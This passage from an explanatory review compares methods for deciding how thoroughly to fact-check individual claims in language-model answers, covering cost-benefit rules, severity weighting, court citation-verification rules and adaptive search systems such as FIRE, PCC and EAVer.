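Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, also warned that such calculations find the best choice only under given conditions, and that it may be smarter to "use some dynamite and alter the conditions". In one case, the cheapest way to reach a required reliability was to give each inspector only 60 items a day, but the company would have struggled to find enough inspectors. After it improved supervision and some physical conditions, the best workload tripled. For claims, the equivalent would be a more accurate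 writing model or a cheaper check. Improvement can be slow, however. In several cases that Papadakis analyzed, the process did not improve enough over a long period to stop full inspection.

### When checking everything is better

In the forty-claim example, a uniform policy has the lowest cost once L exceeds about 83. Reducing the cost of each check can have the same effect, but with L at 20, that cost has to fall below 0.06, about an eighteenth of the original. This is because checking a safe claim prevents an average loss of 0.3, and false alarms offset about 0.24 of that. If the checker never rejected a correct claim, any cost below 0.3 would be low enough. Using one search for several claims also reduces the cost per claim.

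Equal risks also favor checking either every claim or none. If the four expected errors were spread evenly, every claim would have a 10% risk, and Deming's rule would apply to the whole answer, with a break-even L of about 20.4. It would be best to check nothing at an L of 20 and everything at an L of 25, and it would never be best to check only eight claims.

The choice is the same when the signal is uninformative, because the policy must then treat every claim as having a 10% risk, even if the actual risks differ.

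Most real signals are informative but far from perfect. The example assumes that the gate correctly identifies the eight risky claims and so covers 80% of the errors. By the earlier bell-curve estimates, checking the same number of claims selected by a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 would cover only 57% of the errors.

If the gate picks five of the risky claims and three of the safe ones, its selection contains 52% of the errors, and the claims it skips have an average risk of 6% instead of 2.5%. This weaker signal lowers the stakes at which a uniform policy of checking all forty claims is better than checking only the selected eight, from an L of about 83 to about 34.

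Producing the signal also takes resources. With L at 20, knowing exactly which claims are risky saves about 29 units across forty claims compared with checking nothing. The signal is therefore worth at most 0.73 units per claim, equivalent to about three quarters of a check. The weaker signal is worth at most 0.39. A signal that needs several model calls per claim could easily use more than it saves.

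The rule also needs calibrated risk estimates. If a signal gives a score of 0.03 to claims that are wrong 15% of the time, a gate with a threshold of 0.10 will skip claims it should check. A developer can recalibrate the scores by measuring how often claims at each score are wrong.

### Severity as a second dimension

Every claim in the example so far has had the same loss, L, but a wrong drug dose usually does more damage than a wrong publication year. The next table shows how large L must be to justify a check if the other numbers stay the same.

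| Chance that the claim is wrong | Smallest L that justifies a check |
|---|---|
| 40% | 5 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 2.5% | 83 |
| 1% | 208 |

A dose with a 2.5% risk and an L of 200 is worth checking, while a publication year with a 40% risk and an L of 4 is not. A gate that applied a single 10% threshold to the risk of error alone would skip the dose and check the year.

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) estimates severity for claims in answers to veterinary questions. The answers quote excerpts from the articles they cite. A model splits each passage into claims and judges whether the excerpts support them. It separately rates how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). The rating ignores whether the claim is actually wrong, so it estimates L rather than p.

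The score for a passage is the supported share of its total weight. If claim j has harm rating wⱼ, and vⱼ is 1 if the excerpts support it and 0 if they don't, then

$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j^{2.426}(1-v_j)}{\sum_j w_j^{2.426}}$$

The researchers chose the exponent so that level 5 would carry half of the total weight if all five levels were equally common. A level-5 claim therefore counts about 50 times as much as a level-1 claim. For example, a passage might contain three claims: the year of a study (level 1), a side effect (level 3) and a dose (level 5). The passage scores 0.98 if only the year is unsupported and 0.24 if only the dose is unsupported. Without weights, it would score 0.67 in both cases.

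Kartáč and colleagues tested the method on 1,022 passages from six models' answers, containing 4,068 claims. Three annotators, at least one of them a practicing vet, judged each claim. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the total weight of the unsupported claims in each passage correlated at 0.75 with the experts' total, compared with 0.68 for scoring by support alone. Harm ratings did not improve the correlation for the normalized score in the formula (0.78 with the ratings and 0.79 without). That score divides by the passage's total weight, which removes the difference between a passage full of dangerous claims and one full of harmless ones.

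Finding high-risk passages is closer to what a verification policy has to do. The method flags a passage if it contains an unsupported claim with a harm rating of at least 4. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 82% of the passages that the experts considered high-risk, and the experts agreed with 64% of its flags. The figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash were almost the same.

Flagging every passage with an unsupported claim had considerably lower precision than the combined rule. Given the same verdicts on support, it would flag every passage that the combined rule flags, and others. Harm ratings therefore can't find additional high-risk passages, but they reduce the number of false alarms for reviewers.

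Harm ratings are also the main source of the remaining false alarms. For 74% of the 150 passages that GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged, the experts agreed that the claims were unsupported but considered them less harmful than the model did. The experts didn't agree closely with each other either. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47 on harm and 0.62 on support, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kartáč and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement on harm to some annotators being consistently stricter than others.

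VetScore checks every claim and uses harm only to weight the result. But rating harm requires no evidence, so a gate could rate it before the first search and apply a lower risk threshold to doses than to publication years. The study didn't test this approach, which would first require converting a harm rating of 5 into the same unit as the resources a check uses.

### Citations in court filings

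Some courts now require people to check every item in one class. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from the start of 2027 the federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and people who represent themselves to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. If they break the rule, the court can strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine, among other sanctions.

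*In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026) provides that, from June 15, 2026, everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The duty applies to every filing, so no one has to establish first whether AI helped to write it. The court cited the risk of AI inventing cases, but it also wanted to replace a patchwork of local orders about disclosing AI use.

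Other courts cover more than citations. Connecticut's judges require filers to verify both the evidence and the legal authorities that AI tools produce, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), from one judge's chambers, requires a human to check all AI-drafted language for accuracy, even if it has since been edited. A federal court in Texas decided in October 2025 to require all litigants, not just those without a lawyer, to verify AI output, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. An advisory committee to Pennsylvania's highest court was considering a verification duty in November 2026, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify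 AI citations* (2026).

The break-even rule helps explain why checking every citation makes sense. Looking up a case takes little effort and rarely leads to rejecting a real one, while missing a fake one can cause a large loss. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of an employment discrimination case because the plaintiff had missed a deadline. As an alternative ground, it dismissed the appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI.

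Suppose a lookup costs $10 and catches 95% of invented cases, and that leaving one in costs $20,000. The lookup is then worth its cost if more than about 0.05% of citations, or one in 1,900, are invented. It would be difficult to show that any group of citations falls below that threshold, because a developer would need about 5,700 examples without a single error to be 95% confident. Henderson reports that the data consultant Damien Charlotin has found fewer court cases involving invented citations this year, but skipping the lookup would make sense only if the risk fell below the threshold.

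A single invented case can be enough for a sanction, so losses from citations may also not add up as the basic rule assumes. Suppose a filing has 20 citations, each with a 5% chance of being invented, and a lookup always detects an invented one. Without checks, the chance that at least one invented citation remains is 64%. Checking ten lowers it to 40%, and checking all 20 lowers it to zero. The second ten checks therefore prevent more loss than the first ten, which favors checking every citation even when the risks differ somewhat.

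Looking up a legal case confirms that it exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. On HalluHard's research questions, claims that went beyond their source remained common even with web search. Catching such claims requires reading the relevant part of the source, which takes much longer than a lookup. A lawyer could sensibly look up every case and then spend the most reading time on the ones the argument depends on.

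## How do systems decide how hard to check each claim?

The break-even rule starts from the chance that a claim is wrong. Most existing systems instead use the checker's confidence in its verdict before it searches, which is easier to get. They accept claims the checker is confident are true, reject those it is confident are false, and look for evidence on the rest.

When these gates skip the search, the checker still gives a verdict on the claim, based on what it learned in training. Some risky claims are easy to judge this way. If a model often gets dates wrong but the checker can correctly date the end of the Second World War, a search for that date adds nothing. Other claims, such as "Ilse Varnholt was a hydrologist", are probably right but hard to confirm without a search because the person is obscure.

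The idea goes back to systems that decided when to search while they wrote an answer. FLARE, from 2023, searched whenever the next sentence contained low-probability tokens, and other work from that year searched only for questions about less popular subjects.

### Answer now or search again

In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a language model checks each claim and decides after every search whether to search again. It receives the claim and the evidence found so far, starting with none.

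1. The model reasons step by step about whether the claim is true.
2. If it can decide confidently, it answers "true" or "false" and stops.
3. Otherwise, it writes one search query, aimed at information that the evidence doesn't yet contain.
4. The program adds the results to the evidence, and the model returns to step 1.
5. After a fixed number of searches, a different prompt makes the model give a verdict.

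The loop would normally end without a search when the claim is "Canberra is the capital of Australia". To check the year of Varnholt's book, the model might search for the title, find a bookseller's page with no date, and then search library catalogues.

FIRE has no numerical threshold. It prompts the model to answer if the evidence allows it to decide "confidently", and how strict that standard is depends on the model. The method works with any model, but a developer who wants stricter checks for drug doses than for publication years can only reword the prompt.

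Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with SAFE and two other checkers on 559 claims from three test sets. The last column below is estimated from the search fees and the price of about $0.00105 per search.

| Checker | Model | Model fees | Search fees | Searches per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 5.0 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 1.0 |
| SAFE | GPT-4o-mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 5.0 |
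| FIRE | GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 0.3 |

The FIRE paper reports that, on average, FIRE's model fees were 7.6 times lower and its search fees 16.5 times lower than those of rival checkers, with all systems using GPT-4o-mini. Some of those rivals cost much more than SAFE, so the savings against SAFE alone were smaller. FIRE's model fees were about three times lower than SAFE's with GPT-4o-mini and 1.9 times lower with GPT-4o, while its search fees were 15 and 5 times lower, respectively.

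The smaller model searched only a third as often as the larger one, although it presumably has less factual knowledge. It seems to have been overconfident, partly because of its reasoning. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer without writing out its reasoning, it searched about once per claim, and its search fees tripled.

Some of the saving came with lower accuracy. On one of the test sets, FacTool-QA, FIRE with GPT-4o-mini caught 59% of the false claims, while SAFE caught 79%. With GPT-4o, the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%. On the other two sets, the catch rates were within seven percentage points of each other, and neither checker was consistently ahead. Small gaps mean little here because the test sets themselves had wrong labels and entries that weren't really claims. The researchers attributed 44 of the 135 FIRE errors they reviewed to these problems.

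Xie and colleagues also tried to counter overconfidence by requiring at least one search per claim. On Factcheck-Bench, a set of 631 claims, this nearly doubled the search fees. The checker caught 78% of false claims, up from 74%, but accepted 81% of true claims, down from 84%. It caught about six more false claims and rejected about 14 more true ones, for an extra 41 cents. The searches were therefore worthwhile only if missing a false claim does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a true one.

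Another change reduced the number of searches with no apparent loss. The program stopped the loop when two consecutive queries or results were nearly identical, which cut search fees on the same set from $0.44 to $0.29. Models tend to repeat their queries even when the prompt tells them not to.

The choice of model affected cost far more than the choice of searches. On Factcheck-Bench, o1-preview, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, cost $146 in model fees, while GPT-4o-mini cost $0.19. Their F1 scores on false claims were similar, at 0.69 and 0.67. F1 combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were correct.

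FIRE starts checking each claim with no evidence, even if the search for the previous claim already found the right page. EAVer plans the searches for a whole answer together to avoid this.

### Skipping the search on a confident label

FaStfact's gate sets two explicit conditions. The model that extracts the claims also labels each one from memory as "supported", "non-supported", "irrelevant", "likely supported", "likely non-supported" or "unsure". Wan and colleagues accept that label without a search only if it is one of the first three and the model gave it a high enough probability:

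$$C = P_\theta(y \mid x) > \text{threshold}$$

Here x is the claim, y is the label, and θ stands for the model's parameters. With an invented threshold of 0.9, the gate would work like this:

| Claim | Label | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Supported | 0.99 | Accept without a search |
| Sydney hosted the 1996 Olympics | Non-supported | 0.97 | Reject without a search |
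| Varnholt was a hydrologist | Supported | 0.70 | Search |
| Varnholt's book came out in 1972 | Likely supported | 0.95 | Search |

The last claim goes to search even though its label has a high probability, because the label means only that the claim is *likely* to be right. The probability condition guards against a model that labels nearly everything "supported", but not against one that gives a common misconception that label with high probability. The label "supported" can also mislead readers, because it may mean only that the model rated the claim as true.

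Suppose an answer has N sentences and M claims, the extractor reads w sentences at once, and a share s of the claims fails the gate, with q search queries for each claim that fails. Checking the answer then takes N/w + sM model calls and sqM searches. For example, if the extractor reads the whole Varnholt biography at once and half of its six claims fail the gate, checking it with one query per claim takes four model calls and three searches. VeriScore would need nine calls and six searches.

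FaStfact used about a quarter of VeriScore's tokens in Wan and colleagues' comparison, but it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the gate. Reading long stretches of text at once also saves tokens, while opening full web pages uses more. The share of claims that skipped the search can't be determined from the token totals. In their ablation experiment (a test that changes one part of a system at a time), Wan and colleagues varied the length of the stretches but not the threshold.

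Human annotators agreed with FaStfact on whether a claim was supported 92.9% of the time. Agreement was lowest on biographies, at 87.5%, which were also the answers that FaStfact scored much too high. A gate that accepts false claims about little-known people without a search could explain both results, but so could a lenient verdict after the search. Separate agreement rates for skipped and searched claims would show which explanation is right.

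### Choosing the kind of search

FIRE and FaStfact both rely on how sure the model seems in a single pass. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether the model's explanation stays consistent when the prompt steers it one way or the other. Its method, PCC, also uses the result to decide what kind of search to run.

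Certainty comes from the probabilities of the next token when the model has to answer "true" or "false". Let p_T be the total probability of all tokens that mean "true", and p_F the total for "false":

$$\tau = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the two likeliest tokens give the same verdict} \\ |p_T - p_F| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the two most likely tokens are "True" with 60% and "False" with 35%, certainty is 0.25. The exception for matching tokens can overstate certainty. Suppose "True" has 30%, "true" 25%, "False" 24% and "false" 20%. The totals for true and false are close (55% against 44%), but the certainty score is 1 because the top two tokens match. This is probably rare, because models usually favor one spelling.

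To measure consistency, the model writes K explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and K on the assumption that it is false. An NLI model then estimates the probability φ that the explanations in each pair contradict each other, in both directions:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\phi(r_i^+, r_j^-) + \phi(r_j^-, r_i^+)}{2}$$

Here r⁺ is an explanation that assumes the claim is true and r⁻ is one that assumes it is false. Wang and colleagues use the example "The capital of Australia is Sydney". If a model has learned the correct answer, its explanations will mention Canberra under either assumption, so they agree and γ is high. A model that has no information about Varnholt's book might produce explanations that support 1972 under one assumption and dispute it under the other, which gives a low γ.

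Vague explanations rarely contradict each other either, so a high γ doesn't prove that the model knows the answer. PCC therefore looks at both scores, each with its own threshold:

| Certainty | Consistency | What PCC does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Gives its verdict without a search |
| High | Low | Finds the pair of explanations that conflict most and searches for evidence to settle that point |
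| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing and searches for it |
| Low | Low | Starts a deep search, in which the model searches, reads and revises its view several times |

The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at how the scores were distributed. They note that fixed thresholds may not suit other models or subjects.

The harmonic mean of the two scores is better calibrated than the confidence that models state. Wang and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. PCC had a smaller error than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of five models and three test sets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, the error fell from 24 to 13 percentage points.

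However, consistency alone had a smaller error than the combined score in 9 of the 15 cases. The combined score was still off by 13 to 33 points, which is a large error for a score used to decide how hard to check a claim.

The next table gives F1 scores on false claims, first with GPT-4o and then with GPT-4o-mini. SciFact contains scientific claims, FELM-WK contains world-knowledge claims generated by language models, and each HoVER claim combines facts from several Wikipedia passages.

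| Test set | SAFE | FIRE | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.53, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.57 | 0.62, 0.55 |
| FELM-WK | 0.65, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.53 | 0.68, 0.60 |
| HoVER | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.71 |

PCC did best in five of the six comparisons. The FELM-WK scores for SAFE and FIRE are identical to those in the FIRE paper, so Wang and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the checkers again. In that case, the search results and the exact model versions may have differed.

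The deep search may also explain some of PCC's advantage, since neither rival has one. In a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave PCC the same search module as FIRE and changed only the signal that triggers it. PCC still had higher average F1 scores on all three sets. But the paper doesn't report the number of searches, so PCC may have scored better partly by searching more often.

The gain from PCC depended heavily on the model. On FELM-WK, PCC raised the F1 score on false claims from 0.23 to 0.66 with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 0.65 to 0.68 with GPT-4.1. If newer models estimate their own confidence more accurately, PCC may improve their results only slightly.

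The choice of search is also in some doubt. When certainty was high and consistency low, a search aimed at the contradiction did better than a deep search on all three datasets. When certainty was low and consistency high, the paper's table and text give conflicting results for SciFact and HoVER. According to the text, the deep search did better, but PCC doesn't use it in that case.

PCC's signal also takes a lot of computation. With three explanations on each side, every claim would need seven model outputs and 18 NLI comparisons before the first search. Once a claim is extracted, VeriScore checks it with one search and one verdict. PCC could therefore run fewer searches and still use more computation overall, unless the searches it avoids are long. It also needs token probabilities, which some providers don't supply.

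### Searching when the first check is inconclusive

A checker that already has a document can check the claim against it first and search the web only if the result is unclear. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) does this for biomedical and climate claims, each of which comes with one document, such as a paper's abstract.

1. A language model splits the claim into atomic claims of at most 25 words.
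2. The program finds the passage of about 420 characters that best matches each atomic claim.
3. MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained to compare claims with documents, estimates the probability that the passage supports the atomic claim.
4. At 0.80 or above, the program marks the atomic claim as supported. At 0.25 or below, it marks it as refuted.
5. Between 0.25 and 0.80, it searches the web, mainly on trusted sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization's. It adds what it finds to the passage and runs MiniCheck again.
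6. Another language model reads the results and gives a verdict on the whole claim.

If the web evidence conflicts with the document, the system answers "not enough evidence" rather than overruling the document. The thresholds come from a separate calibration study of MiniCheck, in which most of the ambiguous cases fell between them.

The lower threshold is a weak point because MiniCheck's score measures support, which is low both when a passage contradicts a claim and when it doesn't mention the subject. If the document is Varnholt's obituary, which leaves out her home town, the claim that she came from Aarhus might score 0.05. The system would then mark the claim as refuted and never search for the school register that could confirm it. The model that gives the final verdict also receives the document and might correct the mistake, but it wouldn't have the register.

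On 300 biomedical claims, the full system had an F1 score of 66.7%. Vinod and Erk then removed one part at a time:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 66.7% |
| Without web search | 62.0% |
| Without splitting into atomic claims | 60.3% |
| Majority vote in place of the final model | 52.1% |
| MiniCheck alone, for comparison | 60.7% |

Removing the web step lowered the score by 4.7 points, though some of that drop could be chance, since the test used 300 claims. Without splitting, the system did no better than MiniCheck alone, even though it could still search the web. Searching seems to help only when the query is about one specific point. The final model mattered most, so a policy that chooses the right claims to search can still fail when it combines the results.

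Vinod and Erk report that the system searched the web for only a minority of the atomic claims. This suggests a real saving, but the experiments don't include a version that searches for every claim, so it is unclear whether gating the searches reduces accuracy.

### More reasoning for harder claims

Sometimes the evidence is good but the checker misreads it. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad reached more than 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirms the figure, and another gives the equivalent of about $3.7 billion. The checker mistook the two amounts for conflicting evidence. In a sample of 100 numerical claims, the checker abandoned sound reasoning in about 34.

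More searches wouldn't fix this, so their system varies the amount of reasoning. For a simple claim, the checker reasons once and gives a verdict. For a complex one, it produces ten separate lines of reasoning, and a second model picks the best. The second model is trained on examples of reasoning that led to right and wrong verdicts.

The gate that separates simple from complex claims uses the checker's activations. The researchers labeled training claims as simple if the model judged them correctly without breaking them into sub-questions, and as complex otherwise. They then calculated a typical activation pattern for each group at each layer. The gate assigns a new claim to the group whose pattern it resembles more in most layers. It had a precision of 71% against human labels for 100 claims.

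These are the average F1 scores across the three verdicts (true, false and conflicting). QuanTemp contains 2,495 numerical test claims, and ClaimDecomp contains 200 complex claims of other kinds.

| Policy, with Llama-3.1-8B | QuanTemp | ClaimDecomp |
|---|---|---|
| One line of reasoning for every claim | 44.8 | 36.1 |
| Ten for every claim, majority vote | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| Ten for every claim, second model picks | 53.2 | 39.1 |
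| One or ten, depending on the gate | 53.9 | 42.4 |

On QuanTemp, the selective policy was 1.8 times faster than using ten lines of reasoning for every claim, and it scored 0.7 points higher. This is the most direct comparison of a selective and a uniform policy among these studies, because both policies use the same checker and evidence. The gain is small, and a version of the score that gives more weight to common verdicts falls slightly, from 61.0 to 60.8. Less reasoning could plausibly help on simple claims, because even if the first line is right, the second model could pick a worse one from the other nine.

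Much of the benefit comes from the first few extra lines of reasoning. The selective policy scored 50.6 with three lines for complex claims and 51.5 with five. A gate with a middle setting might save more time. Picking the best line is also far from solved. A perfect picker would have scored 72.9 with the same ten lines.

FACTOR, a method from June 2026, adapts NLI checks to the uncertainty of each claim and uses the results to re-rank candidate texts. A claim that appears in every candidate hardly affects the ranking, because its verdict raises or lowers all of them together, but a reader of the top-ranked text may still care whether the claim is true.

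### Would random skipping do as well?

None of these comparisons includes a policy that skips the same number of claims at random, so a good result can mean just that most of the searches were unnecessary. That may well be true on two of FIRE's three test sets, where almost any rule for skipping searches would look good. With GPT-4o and no searches, FIRE's F1 score on false claims was 0.65 on FELM-WK and 0.71 on BingCheck, slightly higher than with searches (0.63 and 0.68).

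Searching did help on FacTool-QA, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how well a system would do if it skipped searches for randomly chosen claims. SAFE makes five searches per claim, so running it on a random fifth of the claims and judging the rest without searching would average one search per claim, about as many as FIRE made across the three datasets.

| Policy, with GPT-4o | Searches per claim | False claims caught on FacTool-QA |
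|---|---|---|
| FIRE without searches | 0 | 54% |
| Random fifth through SAFE (estimate) | 1 | 59% |
| FIRE | About 1 | 71% |
| SAFE | 5 | 77% |

The three measured policies accepted 87–88% of the true claims, so FIRE didn't catch more false claims just by rejecting more claims overall. FIRE may have searched more than average on this set, but even if it had made all its searches there, a random policy with the same number of searches would have caught only about 65% of the false claims. So FIRE's choice of what to search for seems better than chance, although the set contains only 56 false claims and SAFE uses different prompts.

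If running time is proportional to the number of lines of reasoning, a speedup of 1.8 means about half the numerical claims got ten lines. Giving ten lines to a random half would score roughly 49 on QuanTemp, midway between 44.8 and 53.2. The gate scored 53.9, which is clearly better, so it seems to pick out many of the claims that benefit from more reasoning.

These results may not carry over to current models. A newer checker has more factual knowledge and could safely skip more searches. But newer models also make fewer easy mistakes, and a checker trained on similar text may get the remaining harder facts wrong too.

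| System | Signal | What varies | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | The checker's own decision that it can answer | Number of searches | 1.9–3 times lower model fees and 5–15 times lower search fees than SAFE |
| FaStfact | A definite label with a high probability | Search or no search | About 75% fewer tokens than VeriScore, only partly because of the gate |
| PCC | Certainty and consistency | No search, targeted search or deep search | None measured |
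| Vinod and Erk's system | A support score between 0.25 and 0.80 | Document only, or document and web | Web search for only a minority of atomic claims |
| Chungkham and colleagues' system | Complexity, estimated from activations | One or ten lines of reasoning | 1.8 times faster than ten for every claim |

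## What is gained by planning the checks for a whole answer together?

The gates described so far treat each claim separately. This wastes effort even when every claim is worth a search, because claims in an answer often concern the same people and events. Separate searches for Ilse Varnholt's home town, the year she joined the flood service and her time as head of forecasting would probably all return the same obituary, and the checker would read it three times.

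Zheng and colleagues measured this overlap in older pipelines that searched claim by claim. These pipelines made 36 to 104 searches per answer, and 23.5% to 66.5% of the links they received were repeats within the same answer. Links repeated even when the queries were worded differently, so storing the results of past queries wouldn't solve the problem. A search that returns a repeated link can still be useful, because a long page may cover Varnholt's career in one passage and her book in another, and it may take a second query to bring up the second passage.

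### How EAVer groups claims and reuses evidence

EAVer, which Zheng and colleagues published in September 2026, is a single language model that plans and carries out the checks for a whole answer. The main version has 8 billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. It lists the claims and gives each one a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a short label for the person or thing it concerns. Claims with the same label form a group.
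2. It takes the groups in order. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them all from memory.
3. If any claim in the group has medium or low confidence, it searches for evidence on the group.
4. It condenses the results into a one-sentence note with the decisive names, dates and numbers.
5. It judges every claim in the group against the evidence, including the ones it was confident about.
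6. It moves on to the next group. The earlier notes stay in the text it is working from, so it can use them again without another search.

The instructions specify one search per uncertain group and at most eight per answer, but in one published example the model made two searches for a single group.

Suppose EAVer grouped four of the claims in the Varnholt biography under her name and two under her book's title, and rated both groups uncertain. It would make two searches, while VeriScore would make six. The claim about her profession would also be checked, with almost no extra searching, because it shares a group with less certain claims. The drawback is that one query has to cover four claims. If it finds the obituary but not the staff list, the claims about 1958 and the eleven years will lack evidence that separate searches might have found.

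To train the model, Zheng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write example checks that included real searches. They gave it the correct verdicts in advance but told it to reach them through evidence or common knowledge, and they discarded any example that mentioned the answer key. That left 1,447 examples, averaging about 13 claims and 2.2 searches each. The smaller model learned to imitate these steps without seeing the key. An optional second stage of training corrects wrong verdicts without changing the searches.

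### Accuracy and number of searches

The next table gives Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The VeriFastScore test set comes from the same collection as EAVer's training examples. FaStfact-Bench comes from outside that collection, and people labeled its claims.

| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore set | Macro-F1, FaStfact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
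| SAFE | 106.90 | 63.40 | 62.10 |
| FIRE | 37.69 | 63.40 | 69.32 |
| FActScore | 35.88 | 64.83 | 64.58 |
| VeriScore | 19.18 | 63.38 | 60.89 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.62 | 70.55 | 64.99 |
| EAVer | 3.14 | 73.43 | 74.05 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 61.30 | 70.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 65.11 | 72.21 |

EAVer had the highest score on both sets and made 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore, the older method that made the fewest. However, this comparison counts only searches. VeriFastScore judges all the claims in one model call, while EAVer has to stop and resume after every search.

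On FaStfact-Bench, GPT-4.1 without any search scored higher than all five older methods, so searching claim by claim may have added little there, or even done harm. The comparison is rough, though, because each method is scored only on its claims that match one on the reference list. The older methods matched far fewer of the listed claims than EAVer or GPT-4.1 did, so the scores cover partly different claims.

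### Which part of the method saves the searches?

Zheng and colleagues removed one part of EAVer at a time and tested each version on FaStfact-Bench:

| Version | Searches per answer | Length of the working text (tokens) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.10 | 2,474 | 74.05 |
| Without the confidence gate | 7.65 | 4,058 | 72.19 |
| Without grouping | 6.35 | 4,821 | 71.82 |
| Without reusable notes | 5.72 | 4,260 | 72.41 |

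The gate, which lets EAVer skip some claims, saves more searches than any other single component. Even without it, EAVer makes only about half as many searches as VeriFastScore, which averages 15.62 over the two test sets. By this rough comparison, about two thirds of the reduction comes from grouping and reusing evidence, so a uniform policy could also get most of the saving if it planned its searches for the whole answer.

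Searching more also made the verdicts slightly worse. Irrelevant results may have misled the model about claims it would otherwise have judged correctly, as happened when other checkers received longer evidence. A model that learned to work with a gate may also perform worse without one.

Grouping affected accuracy and text length the most. Reusing notes saved the fewest searches. Without the notes, the share of repeated links rose from 0.3% to 7.4%. That is still well below the 23.5% or more in the older pipelines, so grouping probably prevents most of the repetition.

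### Lowest accuracy at medium confidence

Ideally, a confidence-based gate would give the most help to the claims that need it most. On the VeriFastScore set, EAVer's final verdicts were correct for 85.1% of high-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence claims, but only 67.3% of medium-confidence claims, even though the medium-confidence claims qualified for a search.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model writes overly broad queries for high-confidence claims because the subject seems familiar. Their example is "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". A search returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the model can easily confuse the two. A low-confidence claim often contains an unusual name or technical term, which leads to a narrower query and better evidence.

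The mix of claims may also contribute. The training examples used "medium" for familiar subjects with an uncertain date, quantity, name or cause, details that models often get wrong. EAVer accepted about 42% of the unsupported claims on this set, so its accuracy would be lower in any group with a larger share of them, even if the searches worked equally well. Calculating accuracy by confidence level separately for supported and unsupported claims would show how much the queries matter.

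In either case, devoting the most search effort to the claims with the lowest confidence would be a mistake. It might help more to run a second, narrower query for medium-confidence claims, for example by searching for the first edition of Varnholt's book rather than for Varnholt.

### Grouping claims in research reports

Grouping raised EAVer's accuracy, but it can also lower it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested it on research reports written by AI agents, where checking a claim can mean reading several papers. Their checker plans searches, summarizes the documents it finds, asks detailed questions about each one and repeats this if the evidence is insufficient. It can do this for one claim at a time or for a group of related claims. These are the results for 621 claims, using GPT-4.1:

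| Claims checked together | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| 5 | 77.9% | $0.30 |
| 10 | 76.3% | $0.21 |

Checking claims in groups of five raises the error rate by a third, from 16.6% to 22.1%, though Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor. The additional errors are unsupported claims that the checker accepts. Going from groups of five to groups of ten saves only nine more cents per claim.

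Grouping was still a better way to save money than using a simpler checker. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent adapted for checking, cost $0.18 per claim and was right 69.1% of the time. SAFE and FIRE cost very little but were right 55.9% and 58.5% of the time, no better than the roughly 59% that a checker would get by accepting every claim.

The two studies' results probably differ because they tested different kinds of claims and compared grouping with different alternatives. A single page can settle several simple facts about Einstein, and EAVer's ungrouped version made only about six searches per answer. *DeepFact* compared grouping with a thorough investigation of each claim. Its groups of ten used more than four fifths less input text per claim, and some of the text they left out was evidently useful.

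### Sharing the reading

Comparing claims with evidence can also involve repeated work. An NLI model normally reads each claim together with each passage, so 25 claims and 40 passages take 1,000 runs of the model. *E-Verify* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the evidence, as well as the answer, into short statements and uses a model to convert each claim and each evidence statement into a list of numbers once. A smaller network then compares the lists. With 25 claims and 40 evidence statements, the larger model runs 65 times, and the 1,000 comparisons take little computation. *E-Verify* reports competitive accuracy. The method assumes that a search has already found the evidence, and splitting the evidence takes additional work.

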